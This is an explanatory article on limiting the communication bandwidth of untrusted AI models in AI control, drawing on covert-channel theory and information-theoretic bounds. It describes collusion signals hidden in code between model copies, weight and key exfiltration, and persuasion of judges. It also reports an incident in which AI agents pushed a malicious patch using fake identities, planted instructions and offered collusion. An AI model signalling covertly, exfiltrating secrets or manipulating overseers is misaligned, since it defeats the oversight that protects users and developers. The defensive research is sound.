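# Bandwidth limits on untrusted AI outputs in AI control

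## What it means to narrow an untrusted AI's channel

AI control is the part of AI safety research that tries to get useful work from AI systems that may be working against their users. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a statement of plans from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the field as designing and testing "control protocols", safety measures meant to work even when an AI system tries to subvert them. To test a protocol, a red team (people who play the attacker) uses stand-in models to simulate what would happen if a hostile model were deployed.

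One recurring idea in AI control is to limit how much an untrusted AI can communicate. Its operators might cap the length of its messages, make it pick from fixed choices instead of writing freely, reword its answers, or hide part of them from whoever checks the work. They hope this will limit the damage the AI can do by communicating.

Suppose a software company asks a strong AI model to fix a bug in its login code. The model writes a patch of about sixty lines and a paragraph explaining the fix. The company does not know whether the model is honest, so a weaker model that it has more reason to trust rates how suspicious the patch looks. An engineer then looks at the patch and the rating, and accepts or rejects the change.

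The strong model is the *untrusted model*, an AI system that is useful but may be trying to deceive or harm its users. A model counts as untrusted if nobody has ruled out that it is hostile, even if nobody has shown that it is. The weaker model is the *trusted model*, which its users assume is not working against them. Trusted models are usually weaker because a model too limited to plan a careful deception is easier to vouch for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the monitoring of smarter untrusted systems by humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" as a research frontier. It describes the unverified alignment of the overseeing AIs as a core gap.

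A *judge* is any person or model that reads the untrusted model's output and decides what to do with it. The engineer and the weaker model are both judges. The weaker model is also a *monitor*, a judge whose task is to flag suspicious output.

A *channel* here means any route by which one system's behaviour can affect what another system sees. The sixty lines of code and the paragraph of explanation are both channels, and so are the variable names the model picks, the order of its functions, the time it takes to finish, and whether it hands in a patch at all. Narrowing a channel means reducing the number of different things that can come through it. If the company replaces the explanation with a form of four tick-boxes, it narrows that channel a great deal but leaves the code channel as wide as before.

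### Influence, hidden messages and leaks

People who propose narrow channels may be worried about quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One worry is that the untrusted model may have written its explanation to influence the judge into accepting a bad patch. It could persuade the engineer with a plausible account of why an odd-looking line has to be there. Against the monitoring model, it could also use prompt injection, which is text that the monitor wrongly treats as instructions. Casper and colleagues state that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This case is distinct because the message has to influence a judge who is trying to do the job properly and does not want to be influenced.

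Hidden messages between copies of the model work differently. Suppose the company lacks capable monitors and uses a second copy of the strong model to check the first copy's patch. If the two copies share a convention, the code can contain a mark that looks like a style choice to the engineer but signals the second copy to let the patch through. Because the convention already gives the mark its meaning, the message doesn't have to be persuasive, and almost any difference the second copy can detect is enough to carry it. The recipient could also be another copy that works on the same program a week later.

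The model could also leak secrets. While it repairs the login code, it may come across passwords, encryption keys or customer records, and in some settings it may be able to reach its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. It could send these out over a network connection while it works, put them in the patch if outsiders can read the code, or write a patch that sends them once the company runs it. Casper and colleagues list attempted self-exfiltration, in which a model tries to copy itself out of its developer's control, among the behaviours that researchers have observed under specific circumstances in controlled experiments. A cap on outgoing data that makes it infeasible to steal the weights may do nothing to protect an encryption key, because the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a 128-bit key takes 32 characters in hexadecimal, less than one line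 of the patch.

The company could start by deleting the explanation and every code comment before the judges see the patch. That removes most of the text that could have persuaded the engineer. But the second copy can still recognize its mark in the remaining code, and the patch can still send passwords to a stranger when it runs.

The company has the trusted model rewrite the code with new names and a new layout but the same function. This will probably destroy a mark that depended on names and layout. A line that steals passwords will still work, because the rewrite is meant to preserve what the code does. If the trusted model also rewords the explanation, a persuasive false argument will survive, because rewording keeps its meaning.

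The company could instead cut the network connection of the machine where the untrusted model works. Secrets could then no longer leave by that route, but the engineer would still read the same persuasive paragraph.

Narrowing the channel from the model to the engineer does not narrow the channel from the model to the product. The company could show the engineer nothing but a tick next to "bug fixed", which leaves hardly any room for persuasion. But if the engineer says yes, all sixty lines still go into the login code, and the engineer knows almost nothing about them. Narrowing what a judge sees makes the judge harder to manipulate but less informed. Whether that is a good trade depends on what other safeguards apply before the patch is used.

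A case close to the patch example occurred on the live internet in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed a malicious code change to an open-source project and used fake online identities to press the project's human maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

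The pressure on this judge came from the apparent opinions of other people, a channel that few people would have counted as part of the patch. A strict limit on the length of the patch or its description would not have blocked those opinions. The same agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI tools might pick them up, and one agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, along with accounts and files that later agents found and reused. Those messages were public, so a defence against hidden signals would not have helped. AISI describes no theft of secrets, but its monitoring of outgoing data still raised the alarm. It flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and the staff who investigated found the malicious code change.

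The episode is limited evidence because the conditions were unusual, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and AISI could not tell to what extent the agent thought it was acting in a fictional scenario. It does show that a model can attempt several of these things in a single piece of work. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

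### From confined programs to AI control

The idea of limiting a channel that one cannot close is much older than AI control. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program, the "service", that belongs to somebody else. Even if the computer prevents the service from touching anything the customer has not given it, the service may not do what its owner advertised, or it may leak the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing the leak the *confinement problem*.

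Some leaks are crude, such as a file that the owner collects later. A subtler leak uses the customer's bill. The owner has to get a copy, so the service can encode data in it. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills can reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. A service can also send a signal by varying how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the changes in speed. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody meant to carry information, *covert channels*.

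Total isolation would stop the leaks. The confined program would keep no memory between uses and call no other program, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. A more workable rule, "masking", lets the customer determine everything that the service puts into the bill and the covert channels. The customer works out the bill from published terms, as in an industrial purchase order, and the service may turn the job down. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's behaviour match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing it down. Because this can take substantial resources, Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels, an idea from which every bandwidth limit in AI control descends.

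Lampson's confinement problem fits the patch example well but not completely. The service corresponds to the untrusted model, and the owner who studies the bill corresponds to the colluding copy or to an accomplice outside the company, but nobody in Lampson's paper corresponds to the engineer. The recipient of a leak always wants the message and helps to decode it. The theory that grew out of the confinement problem therefore applies directly to hidden messages and stolen secrets, but only indirectly to whether a short message can corrupt an honest reader.

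Lampson also set aside the harm most like a sabotaged patch, which is a service that does not perform as advertised. He thought this problem had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and that the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence for a claim. AI control cannot set the problem aside so easily, because a login flaw can't serve as evidence until someone notices it, and by then the damage may be done.

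The US Department of Defense addressed leakage in its criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, first published on 15 August 1983 and adopted as a department standard in December 1985. The criteria required developers of systems in the higher security classes to look for covert channels and determine how fast each could carry information. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) credits Lampson with introducing the notion of covert communication. It gives three ways to deal with a known channel: remove it, keep its bandwidth below a set limit, or record its use to deter people from exploiting it.

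Two of the guide's points carry over to AI. The first is that whether a channel counts as covert depends on the security policy in force, so the same flow of information can be legitimate in one system and a violation in another. The explanation attached to the patch is a normal part of the work in most companies, and becomes an illicit channel only under a rule that allows nothing but code to reach the judge. The National Computer Security Center also held that covert channels matter to rules that protect reliable data from unreliable sources (integrity) as well as to rules that keep secrets in (secrecy). This second point is closer to the engineer's problem, but it still concerns whether information crosses a boundary, and a judge has to let some of it cross.

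In *universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano suggested breaking large questions into pieces too small to contain an argument that could turn a human overseer against the job. This would make a group of such overseers harder to attack than any one of them.

The idea has reappeared in AI control in several forms. AISI's list of research it would like to see includes paraphrasers, models that reword a text while keeping its meaning, as one technique for preventing collusion when one untrusted model monitors another. Casper and colleagues note that monitoring may cover a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal workings. Designers can deliberately withhold some of these from the monitor, as the company did when it deleted the explanation. In trusted editing, a trusted model revises the untrusted model's work before anyone uses it, so the patch that enters the login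 code is not quite the one the untrusted model wrote.

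## Measuring how much a channel can carry

Four tick-boxes are a narrower channel than a paragraph of explanation, but the company needs a common measure to compare them with a twenty-word reply, or with a model that can choose when to answer. Information theory provides one. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and ignores its meaning. The amount of information a message carries then depends on which other messages the sender could have sent.

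### From bits to capacity

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A set of M messages can carry at most log₂ M bits in one use, so a form with four tick-boxes, which allows 16 combinations, carries at most 4 bits. Shannon preferred the logarithm to the plain count partly because it lets amounts of information be added. Two such forms allow 16 × 16 = 256 combinations and carry at most 4 + 4 = 8 bits.

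The count has to include everything the judge can observe. If the engineer also sees when the form arrived, and the model can choose any minute within an hour, the arrival time can carry up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, which is more than the form itself carries.

Some messages are likelier than others, and a rare message tells the reader more than a common one. *Entropy* is the average information per message:

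H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the sender picks message x. A single box that the model ticks nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when the reader already knows which message will be sent, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all M messages are equally likely. The maximum is the safer figure for security. An honest model might tick "bug fixed" nearly every time, so its past forms would contain little information, but a dishonest model can send a full bit through the same box by leaving it empty half the time.

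Noise reduces what gets through. *Mutual information* measures how much the received message Y reveals about the sent message X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains after the reader sees Y. If a fault reverses a random quarter of the ticks, and the model uses both settings equally often, each tick carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

The sender cannot change the noise but can choose how often to use each message. *Capacity* is the mutual information under the best possible choice:

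C = max I(X;Y)

In Shannon's example, a noiseless teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol. Shannon showed that suitable codes can get close to a channel's capacity over long messages, and that no code can reliably exceed it.

When symbols take different amounts of time, capacity per second is more useful than capacity per use. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, defines capacity in this case as the maximum of the mutual information divided by the average time per symbol. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, so the judge sees only identical answers, but the model can give each one after either one second or two. If it uses both delays equally often, it sends one bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits per second. If it picks the short delay about 62 percent of the time, it reaches the capacity of 0.69 bits per second.

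Capacity also depends on what the reader knows. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected Shannon's theory to models of computer systems and illustrated the point with a two-state machine. Every input from any user flips the state, and user X tries to send information to user Y, who watches the state. If Y knows how many times the other users flipped it, X can send one bit per observation. If, as far as Y can tell, that number is equally likely to be odd or even, X can send nothing. In between, the capacity is one bit minus the entropy of Y's uncertainty about whether the number is odd or even.

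The same thing can happen to a patch. If the trusted model shuffles the functions at random, a colluding copy can no longer read a signal encoded in their original order. But a copy that can reproduce the random choices can undo the shuffle and read the signal perfectly. Paraphrasers add noise to text in a similar way, and researchers have measured how much capacity remains afterwards.

Adding noise can also hurt honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database that keeps copies of its data at several security levels and makes a change only if every user involved votes for it. A hostile program can signal to a less privileged user by blocking a change or letting it pass. The system can add noise to this signal by making other users' votes fail at random. With 13 other users and no random failures, the channel carries one bit per attempt. If each vote fails 10 percent of the time, the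 capacity drops to about 0.15 bits, but an honest user then needs nearly five attempts, on average, to get a change through.

### Why capacity is not bandwidth

Security engineers often call capacity "bandwidth". The National Computer Security Center did so in its guide to covert channels, where the "maximum attainable bandwidth" of a channel means its capacity. Moskowitz and Kang object because communication engineers already use the word for something else, the range of frequencies that a signal occupies. For a continuous signal of bandwidth W and average power P, with white noise of power N, Shannon's formula is

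C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

A channel's capacity depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise, as well as on bandwidth. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz can carry 3,000 bits per second when the signal is as strong as the noise, and 12,000 when it is 15 times as strong.

Below, "capacity" has Shannon's meaning. "Bandwidth" appears only where a source uses it to mean capacity, or in the loose phrase "bandwidth limit", which covers any restriction on how much an AI system can communicate.

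### The government's thresholds

The US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computer systems classed a covert channel as "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could display it.

The criteria treated channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because systems that handled several levels of secrecy contained many slow channels built deeply into their design, and slowing these channels further could also slow the system for legitimate users. For channels that could exceed one bit in ten seconds, the criteria advised developers to provide a way to record their use where possible, so that administrators could detect a serious leak.

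The National Computer Security Center analyzed two real channels in the Secure Xenix operating system to see where they fell on this scale. In the first, one program signals by filling the table that tracks files, and another program checks whether it can still open a file. This channel had a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. The second channel, which depended on whether a directory was empty, had a capacity of only 0.512 bits per second, which would have been acceptable under the criteria.

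Even a channel that carries one bit per second can send a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. In a day it can carry 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes, which is several pages of plain text. But sending 500 gigabytes of model weights at that speed would take about 127,000 years.

The National Computer Security Center conceded that no specific policy justified the thresholds, and it gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the application. One system processes up to 10,000 satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could get about 18 images an hour through it, less than 0.2 percent of the total, and would probably be noticed before getting many more. The other system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a hundred-thousandth as fast, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. The Center suggested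 limiting the second system's channel to 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before the spy had all of it.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought it was a mistake to tolerate even slow channels. They doubted that many security officers care only about how quickly data leaks and not whether it leaks. They accepted that a slow channel can be harmless if the data stops being secret before it gets out. But if one yes-or-no answer is enough to compromise a system, even a very slow channel may deliver it in time. They wanted designers to avoid covert channels altogether, for example by giving each level of secrecy its own processors. A company that uses an untrusted model cannot go that far, because its judges have to see some of the model's work.

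The thresholds lost official force on 1 January 2000, when the US government withdrew the criteria along with the rest of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985). The current federal catalogue of security controls still covers covert channels, but it has no universal limit that an AI developer could copy. Each organisation sets its own maximum, according to the catalogue text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*. The covert channel control is also absent from the standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*.

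### A channel with zero capacity that still leaks

Even a well-chosen capacity limit may not protect a short secret, because capacity is a long-run average. The average can also understate the protection, as in an example from Proctor and Neumann. A channel delivers one bit every 1,000 seconds, and each bit has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Its capacity is 0.19 bits per use, so a long, well-coded message would take about an hour and a half per bit. A spy who wants only one yes-or-no answer cannot spread the errors over a long message, so the program has to repeat the answer for around five hours before the spy can be 99 percent sure of it.

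Moskowitz and Kang constructed a channel for which the measurement errs in the opposite and more dangerous direction. The channel has no noise, and each message is written in two symbols. The first symbol sent takes 1 tick (any fixed unit of time), the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the nth takes 2^(n−1).

After n symbols, the sender has chosen one of 2^n possible messages, which is n bits. Sending the n symbols takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2^n − 1) bits per tick. Each extra symbol adds one to the top of this fraction and roughly doubles the bottom, so the rate approaches zero as the message gets longer. Capacity is the limit of this rate, so it is zero.

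| Bits sent | Ticks needed | Average bits per tick | Time if a tick is one second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 second |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.0098 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.000019 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 0.000000028 | 34 years |

The channel can still deliver any 4-bit message in 15 ticks without error. If a tick is one second, the channel protects a 64-bit key very well, since sending one would take about 585 billion years, but it doesn't protect the answer to a yes-or-no question, which gets through in the first second.

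In Moskowitz and Kang's other, cruder example, a channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, because capacity is an average over time and the 100 bits add less to that average the longer it runs. The National Computer Security Center used the term "transient" for channels that pass a fixed amount of data and then disappear. It thought they might seem an irrelevant threat but wanted developers to analyse any that could leak a large volume, though leaking a secret as short as a key does not take a large volume.

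To deal with such cases, Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. It states what a system's owners will tolerate in terms of three factors:

- the length of the message in bits
- the time it takes to get through
- its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives

The owners must decide, for instance, whether it matters if a 10-bit message takes a second or a week to send, and how garbled a message must be before it stops being a threat. They can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang did not recommend particular values.

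The criterion would have to be very strict for two copies of an untrusted model that review each other's patches. The first copy needs to send only one bit, "approve this", and can take as long as the review lasts to send it. If the review lasts an hour, a channel of one bit per hour is enough, which is 3,600 times slower than the rate the old criteria accepted. The signal might not need to be reliable either, because a copy that gets its bad patches approved three times out of four could still do a lot of damage.

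### Four limits that are easy to confuse

A "bandwidth limit" for an AI system can mean any of four restrictions. These restrictions protect against different harms, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

A *rate limit* caps the number of bits sent per second. It works best against leaks of very large secrets, such as a model's weights, or secrets that soon expire, such as a key that changes every few hours. It does not cap the total, so a patient sender can eventually get anything out. It does little about hidden signals, because a copy of the model may need only one bit, and nothing about influence, because a misleading paragraph can be just as convincing to an engineer when it arrives slowly.

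A *limit on total volume* caps the number of bits sent over the life of the system or over one task. This is the most direct defence against leaks, but the cap has to be well below the size of the secret. If 100 bits of a 128-bit key leak, a computer can quickly try the remaining 268 million or so possibilities. A volume limit also restricts how detailed a plan one copy of a model can leave for another. It cannot stop a one-bit signal without stopping all communication.

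A *limit on the length of one message* caps the number of characters or words that a judge reads at a time. It is mainly meant to reduce influence, because a very short message has no room for a long misleading argument. But even ten characters drawn from 26 letters and a space allow about 206 trillion combinations, or 47.5 bits, far too many for anyone to check in advance. Shannon estimated that the structure of English fixes roughly half of what people write, so ordinary phrases of that length would carry only about half as much information. A hostile model has no reason to stick to ordinary phrases unless something forces it to. The limit also does little to prevent leaks if the model can send any number of short messages.

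A *limit on the size of the message set* caps how many different messages the judge could receive, though each message can be long. For example, a company could write 16 one-page explanations in advance and let the model choose among them, so each choice would carry at most 4 bits. This limit addresses influence most directly, because the company can test how judges react to every page before the model sends any of them, and because the size of the set bounds how much the model's choice can affect the judge. It also limits what one copy can signal to another in a single use, although 4 bits are more than enough to signal "approve this". Preventing leaks also requires a limit on the number of uses, since 64 such choices are enough to send a 256-bit key.

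## What a limit on the number of messages guarantees

Suppose the company lets its untrusted model read a server's logs and pick one of 1,024 numbered repair instructions, such as "restart the database", for an engineer to carry out. The company's staff wrote the instructions, so the model cannot argue or explain. It can still do harm by picking the wrong instruction at the wrong moment. For example, restarting the database during a backup might destroy customer records. But because the company knows how many instructions there are, it can set an upper limit on the chance of such harm that holds however clever the model is.

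### The counting bound

Let S be the situation, here the state of the server that night. The sender sees S and picks a message y from a set Y of |Y| messages. The judge responds to each message by a fixed rule. For each y, let R(y) be the set of situations in which the judge's response to y would be disastrous.

Now assume that for every fixed y, the situation falls in R(y) with probability at most p. If p is one in a million, an engineer who restarted the database every night without reading the logs would cause a disaster on at most one night in a million. The same bound would hold if the engineer instead followed any one of the other 1,023 instructions every night.

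The sender does not have to pick its message blindly. It can look at S and choose whichever message would do the most damage. Even so,

P(disaster) ≤ |Y| × p

To prove this, suppose a disaster occurs. Then S lies in R(y) for the message the sender picked, so S lies in at least one of the sets R(y). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the *union bound*. There are |Y| sets, each with probability at most p, so the sum is at most |Y| × p. If f(S) is the message that the sender picks in situation S, the argument is

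P(S ∈ R(f(S))) ≤ Σ P(S ∈ R(y)) ≤ |Y| × p

where the sum runs over all the messages in Y. The sender's strategy f appears only on the left, so its intelligence and its motives make no difference. A sender that picks partly at random does no better, because the bound holds for each outcome of its random choices.

| Bits | Messages | Highest possible chance of disaster if p is one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
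| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6.6% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no guarantee |

With ten bits, the company's risk of a disaster is at most about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, |Y| × p is more than 1, so the limit guarantees nothing. To keep the risk below some level r, the company can allow at most log₂(r/p) bits. Making every instruction a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster allows only about ten more bits.

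In some cases the sender can do exactly as much damage as the bound allows. John Wentworth's *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* gives the example of a channel guarded by a random 50-bit password. A sender who knows the password always gets through, while one who has to guess succeeds with probability 2^−50, less than one in a quadrillion. The example refuted Wentworth's conjecture that observing some extra bits lets a system steer the world by at most that many extra bits, because 50 bits of knowledge multiplied the chance of success by 2^50. In terms of the counting bound, the lock is the judge, p is 2^−50, and a set of 2^50 messages makes |Y| × p equal to 1, which is the informed sender's chance of success. If that sender could use only 2^40 of the possible passwords, it would succeed one time in 1,024, which also equals |Y| × p.

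The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that each message is dangerous in different situations. If the same rare situations make every message dangerous, the chance of disaster is at most p, however many messages there are.

In *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents* (Özgüler, 2026), an AI adviser that an attacker may be influencing proposes changes to how a quantum computer corrects its own errors. A separate evaluator accepts a proposal only if it would be an improvement under every noise condition compatible with recent calibration measurements, after allowing for how much the noise may have changed since then. If that allowance is right, a harmful proposal can get through only when the measurements wrongly rule out the true noise condition, and the adviser's proposals don't affect how likely that is. The evaluator can therefore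 check any number of proposals against the same measurements without raising the risk. Each new set of measurements does add risk. If each set has a 1 percent chance of ruling out the true condition, the union bound on the total risk reaches 100 percent after 100 sets and no longer guarantees anything.

The ceiling also applies only to the overall chance of disaster, before anyone knows which message the sender will pick. If the sender uses instruction 12 on one night in a million, that instruction could lead to disaster every time without breaking the ceiling.

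### Where the argument comes from

The counting bound comes from statistics. Data scientists often set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to check whether a model built on the rest also works on new data. The first check is reliable. But if they use the result to change the model and then check it on the same holdout set, the new model may fit chance patterns in that set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records with random labels, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst, which was not designed to deceive anyone, used both sets to choose 500 out of 10,000 variables and built a simple model from them. The model scored over 63 percent on the holdout set.

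Dwork and colleagues proved the counting bound for repeated analyses of one dataset. The dataset is the situation, the results of earlier analyses are the message, and the next analysis is the response. A disaster is a conclusion that holds for this dataset but not for the world. If the earlier results fit in k bits, they can lead to at most 2^k different next analyses. If each of these would mislead the analyst on at most a fraction p of datasets, the chance of a misleading conclusion is at most 2^k × p. The proof doesn't depend on how the data arose or why the analyst chose each step, so it applies unchanged to a hostile sender.

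### Repeated use

Ten one-bit exchanges count as ten bits. After ten yes-or-no answers, the judge has seen one of 1,024 possible histories, and the next response can depend on the whole history. Dwork and colleagues therefore multiply the sizes of the successive message sets. The company must also show that the judge's response is rarely disastrous after each complete history, which is harder than showing it for "yes" and "no" separately. If the judge acts after every answer, not just the last, the company must add the bounds for all ten steps, which gives (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) × p = 2,046p, or about 0.2 percent.

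Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how messages that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. An Oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Suppose its designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each of the 32 possible messages from either Oracle may be safe on its own, but some of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous, and the two Oracles could collude to produce one of those. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if the designers can check and reward the first Oracle's message before they run the second Oracle. A single Oracle that answers many questions poses the same danger unless it cares only about the reward for its next answer.

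The bound grows much more slowly with the number of messages if the judge responds to each one without knowing the others. Suppose ten engineers each respond to one yes-or-no answer and don't know the other nine. Each response is disastrous with probability at most 2p, so the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most 20p, or 20 in a million if p is one in a million. This bound doesn't cover disasters that only a combination of responses would cause.

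A judge with a full memory can also keep the number of histories down if one of the answers is rare. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set and stops after a fixed number of answers that signal a problem. The company could do the same with an untrusted model that checks 100 log files and can raise an alarm about each. Without a limit on alarms, there are 2^100 possible histories and no guarantee. If the company ignores everything after the second alarm, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 histories. With p at one in a million, the ceiling on the chance of disaster at the end is about 0.5 percent. However, if there are more than two real problems, the company will miss the rest.

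### Max-information, averages and noise

Counting messages is a crude way to measure how much a sender can tell the judge about the situation. Dwork and colleagues introduced a more general measure, *max-information*. It is the smallest k such that, for every situation s and message y,

P(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2^k × P(S = s)

If the max-information is k bits, no message makes any situation more than 2^k times as likely as it was before, so the chance of disaster is at most 2^k × p.

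This definition is stricter than a limit on the number of messages. Suppose a sender has a single tick-box and ticks it only in one situation, which has a probability of one in a million. A tick would make that situation a million times as likely, so the max-information is about 20 bits, even though the box carries at most one. To handle such cases, Dwork and colleagues also define an approximate version, which permits exceptions with a small total probability β and adds β to the bound. For a limited message set, this yields a ceiling of 2√(|Y| × p), which is 6.4 percent for 1,024 messages and a p of one in a million. Multiplying p by the number of messages gives a ceiling of only 0.1 percent. Approximate max-information is useful because it also covers long outputs that depend only weakly on the data, such as those of differentially private algorithms, which use randomness to hide the influence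 of any single record. An analyst can mix both kinds of output and add up the bits.

A limit on the average amount of information is much less useful. Suppose the judge does something disastrous whenever the message matches a random 20-bit password, so any fixed message has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The sender sends the correct password a random 5 percent of the time and a blank message otherwise. The mutual information is 0.05 × 20 = 1 bit, yet a disaster happens 5 percent of the time. With only two possible messages, which can also carry one bit, the chance of a disaster would be at most about two in a million.

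*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) proves that when the mutual information is I bits, the chance of disaster is at most (I + 1)/log₂(1/p). For one bit, this bound is 10 percent when p is one in a million and still 6.7 percent when p is one in a billion. An operator who wants strong protection against rare disasters should therefore limit the number of possible messages, not just the average information in them.

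Noise makes counting too pessimistic, because some of the sender's choices never reach the judge intact. A tighter measure for this case is *maximal leakage*, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define in terms of guessing. If a channel leaks ℓ bits about S, then seeing its output multiplies a spy's chance of correctly guessing any secret related to S by at most 2^ℓ. The formula is

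L = log₂ Σ max P(y|x)

Leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over every message y that the judge could receive, where each term is the highest probability with which any input x produces y. A noiseless channel with |Y| messages leaks log₂ |Y| bits. Leakage is zero only if the output is independent of the input.

*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) proves that the chance of disaster is at most 2^L × p, where L is the channel's maximal leakage in bits. The factor 2^L is the sum, over every message that could be received, of its highest probability under any sent message. For a noiseless channel, this gives the counting bound. For a tick-box that a fault reverses a quarter of the time, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so the ceiling is 1.5p instead of 2p. Ten such boxes with independent faults have a ceiling of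 about 58p, compared with 1,024p from the plain count. If p is one in a million, the ceiling for 20 boxes is 0.33 percent, while the plain count gives a bound above 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. These figures hold only if the sender cannot predict the faults, because otherwise it will reverse its own ticks to compensate.

Capacity is the wrong measure here. The faulty tick-box has a capacity of only 0.19 bits, which would imply a ceiling of 1.14p, but the sender can reach 1.5p. Issa and colleagues explain that capacity covers only what a receiver can reconstruct reliably, while a spy may be satisfied with a better chance at a guess. Maximal leakage, however, still averages over the messages that might arrive. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes a variant called pointwise maximal leakage, which measures what a single message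 gives away and so is better suited to cases like the instruction that arrives one night in a million.

### When the guarantee fails

The counting bound depends on four conditions:

- Every message in the set is disastrous in at most a fraction p of situations.
- The judge's rule is fixed before the sender sees the situation.
- The count of messages includes everything that the judge can observe.
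- The sender does not control the situation.

A judge might have to accept or reject changes that outside contributors send in, with advice from the untrusted model on each one. If 30 percent of the changes are dangerous and one possible message is a phrase that makes the judge approve anything, that message leads to disaster in 30 percent of situations. The model can send it every time, even if all the other messages are harmless.

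Reducing the number of messages does not help if one of those left is a phrase that makes the judge accept every dangerous change. If that phrase is the only message allowed, the channel carries zero bits and its maximal leakage is zero, but the phrase still works because it does not need to tell the judge anything about the situation. Limits on information protect only against messages that do harm because the sender has matched them to the situation. Only experiments can show whether phrases that work regardless of the situation exist for people or AI models.

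With a small message set, the company can look for such a phrase in advance, but this takes a lot of testing if p has to be very small. To be 95 percent confident that one message causes a disaster less than once in a million times, the company needs about 3 million random trials without a disaster. Testing 1,024 messages this way takes roughly 3 billion trials. A model could perhaps judge that many cases, but an engineer could not, so for human judges the company will usually estimate p by reading the messages and thinking about what could go wrong.

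If the company limits only the length of messages, there are too many possible messages to test. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. But a single dangerous phrase shorter than the estimate, if everyone overlooked it, would defeat this protection.

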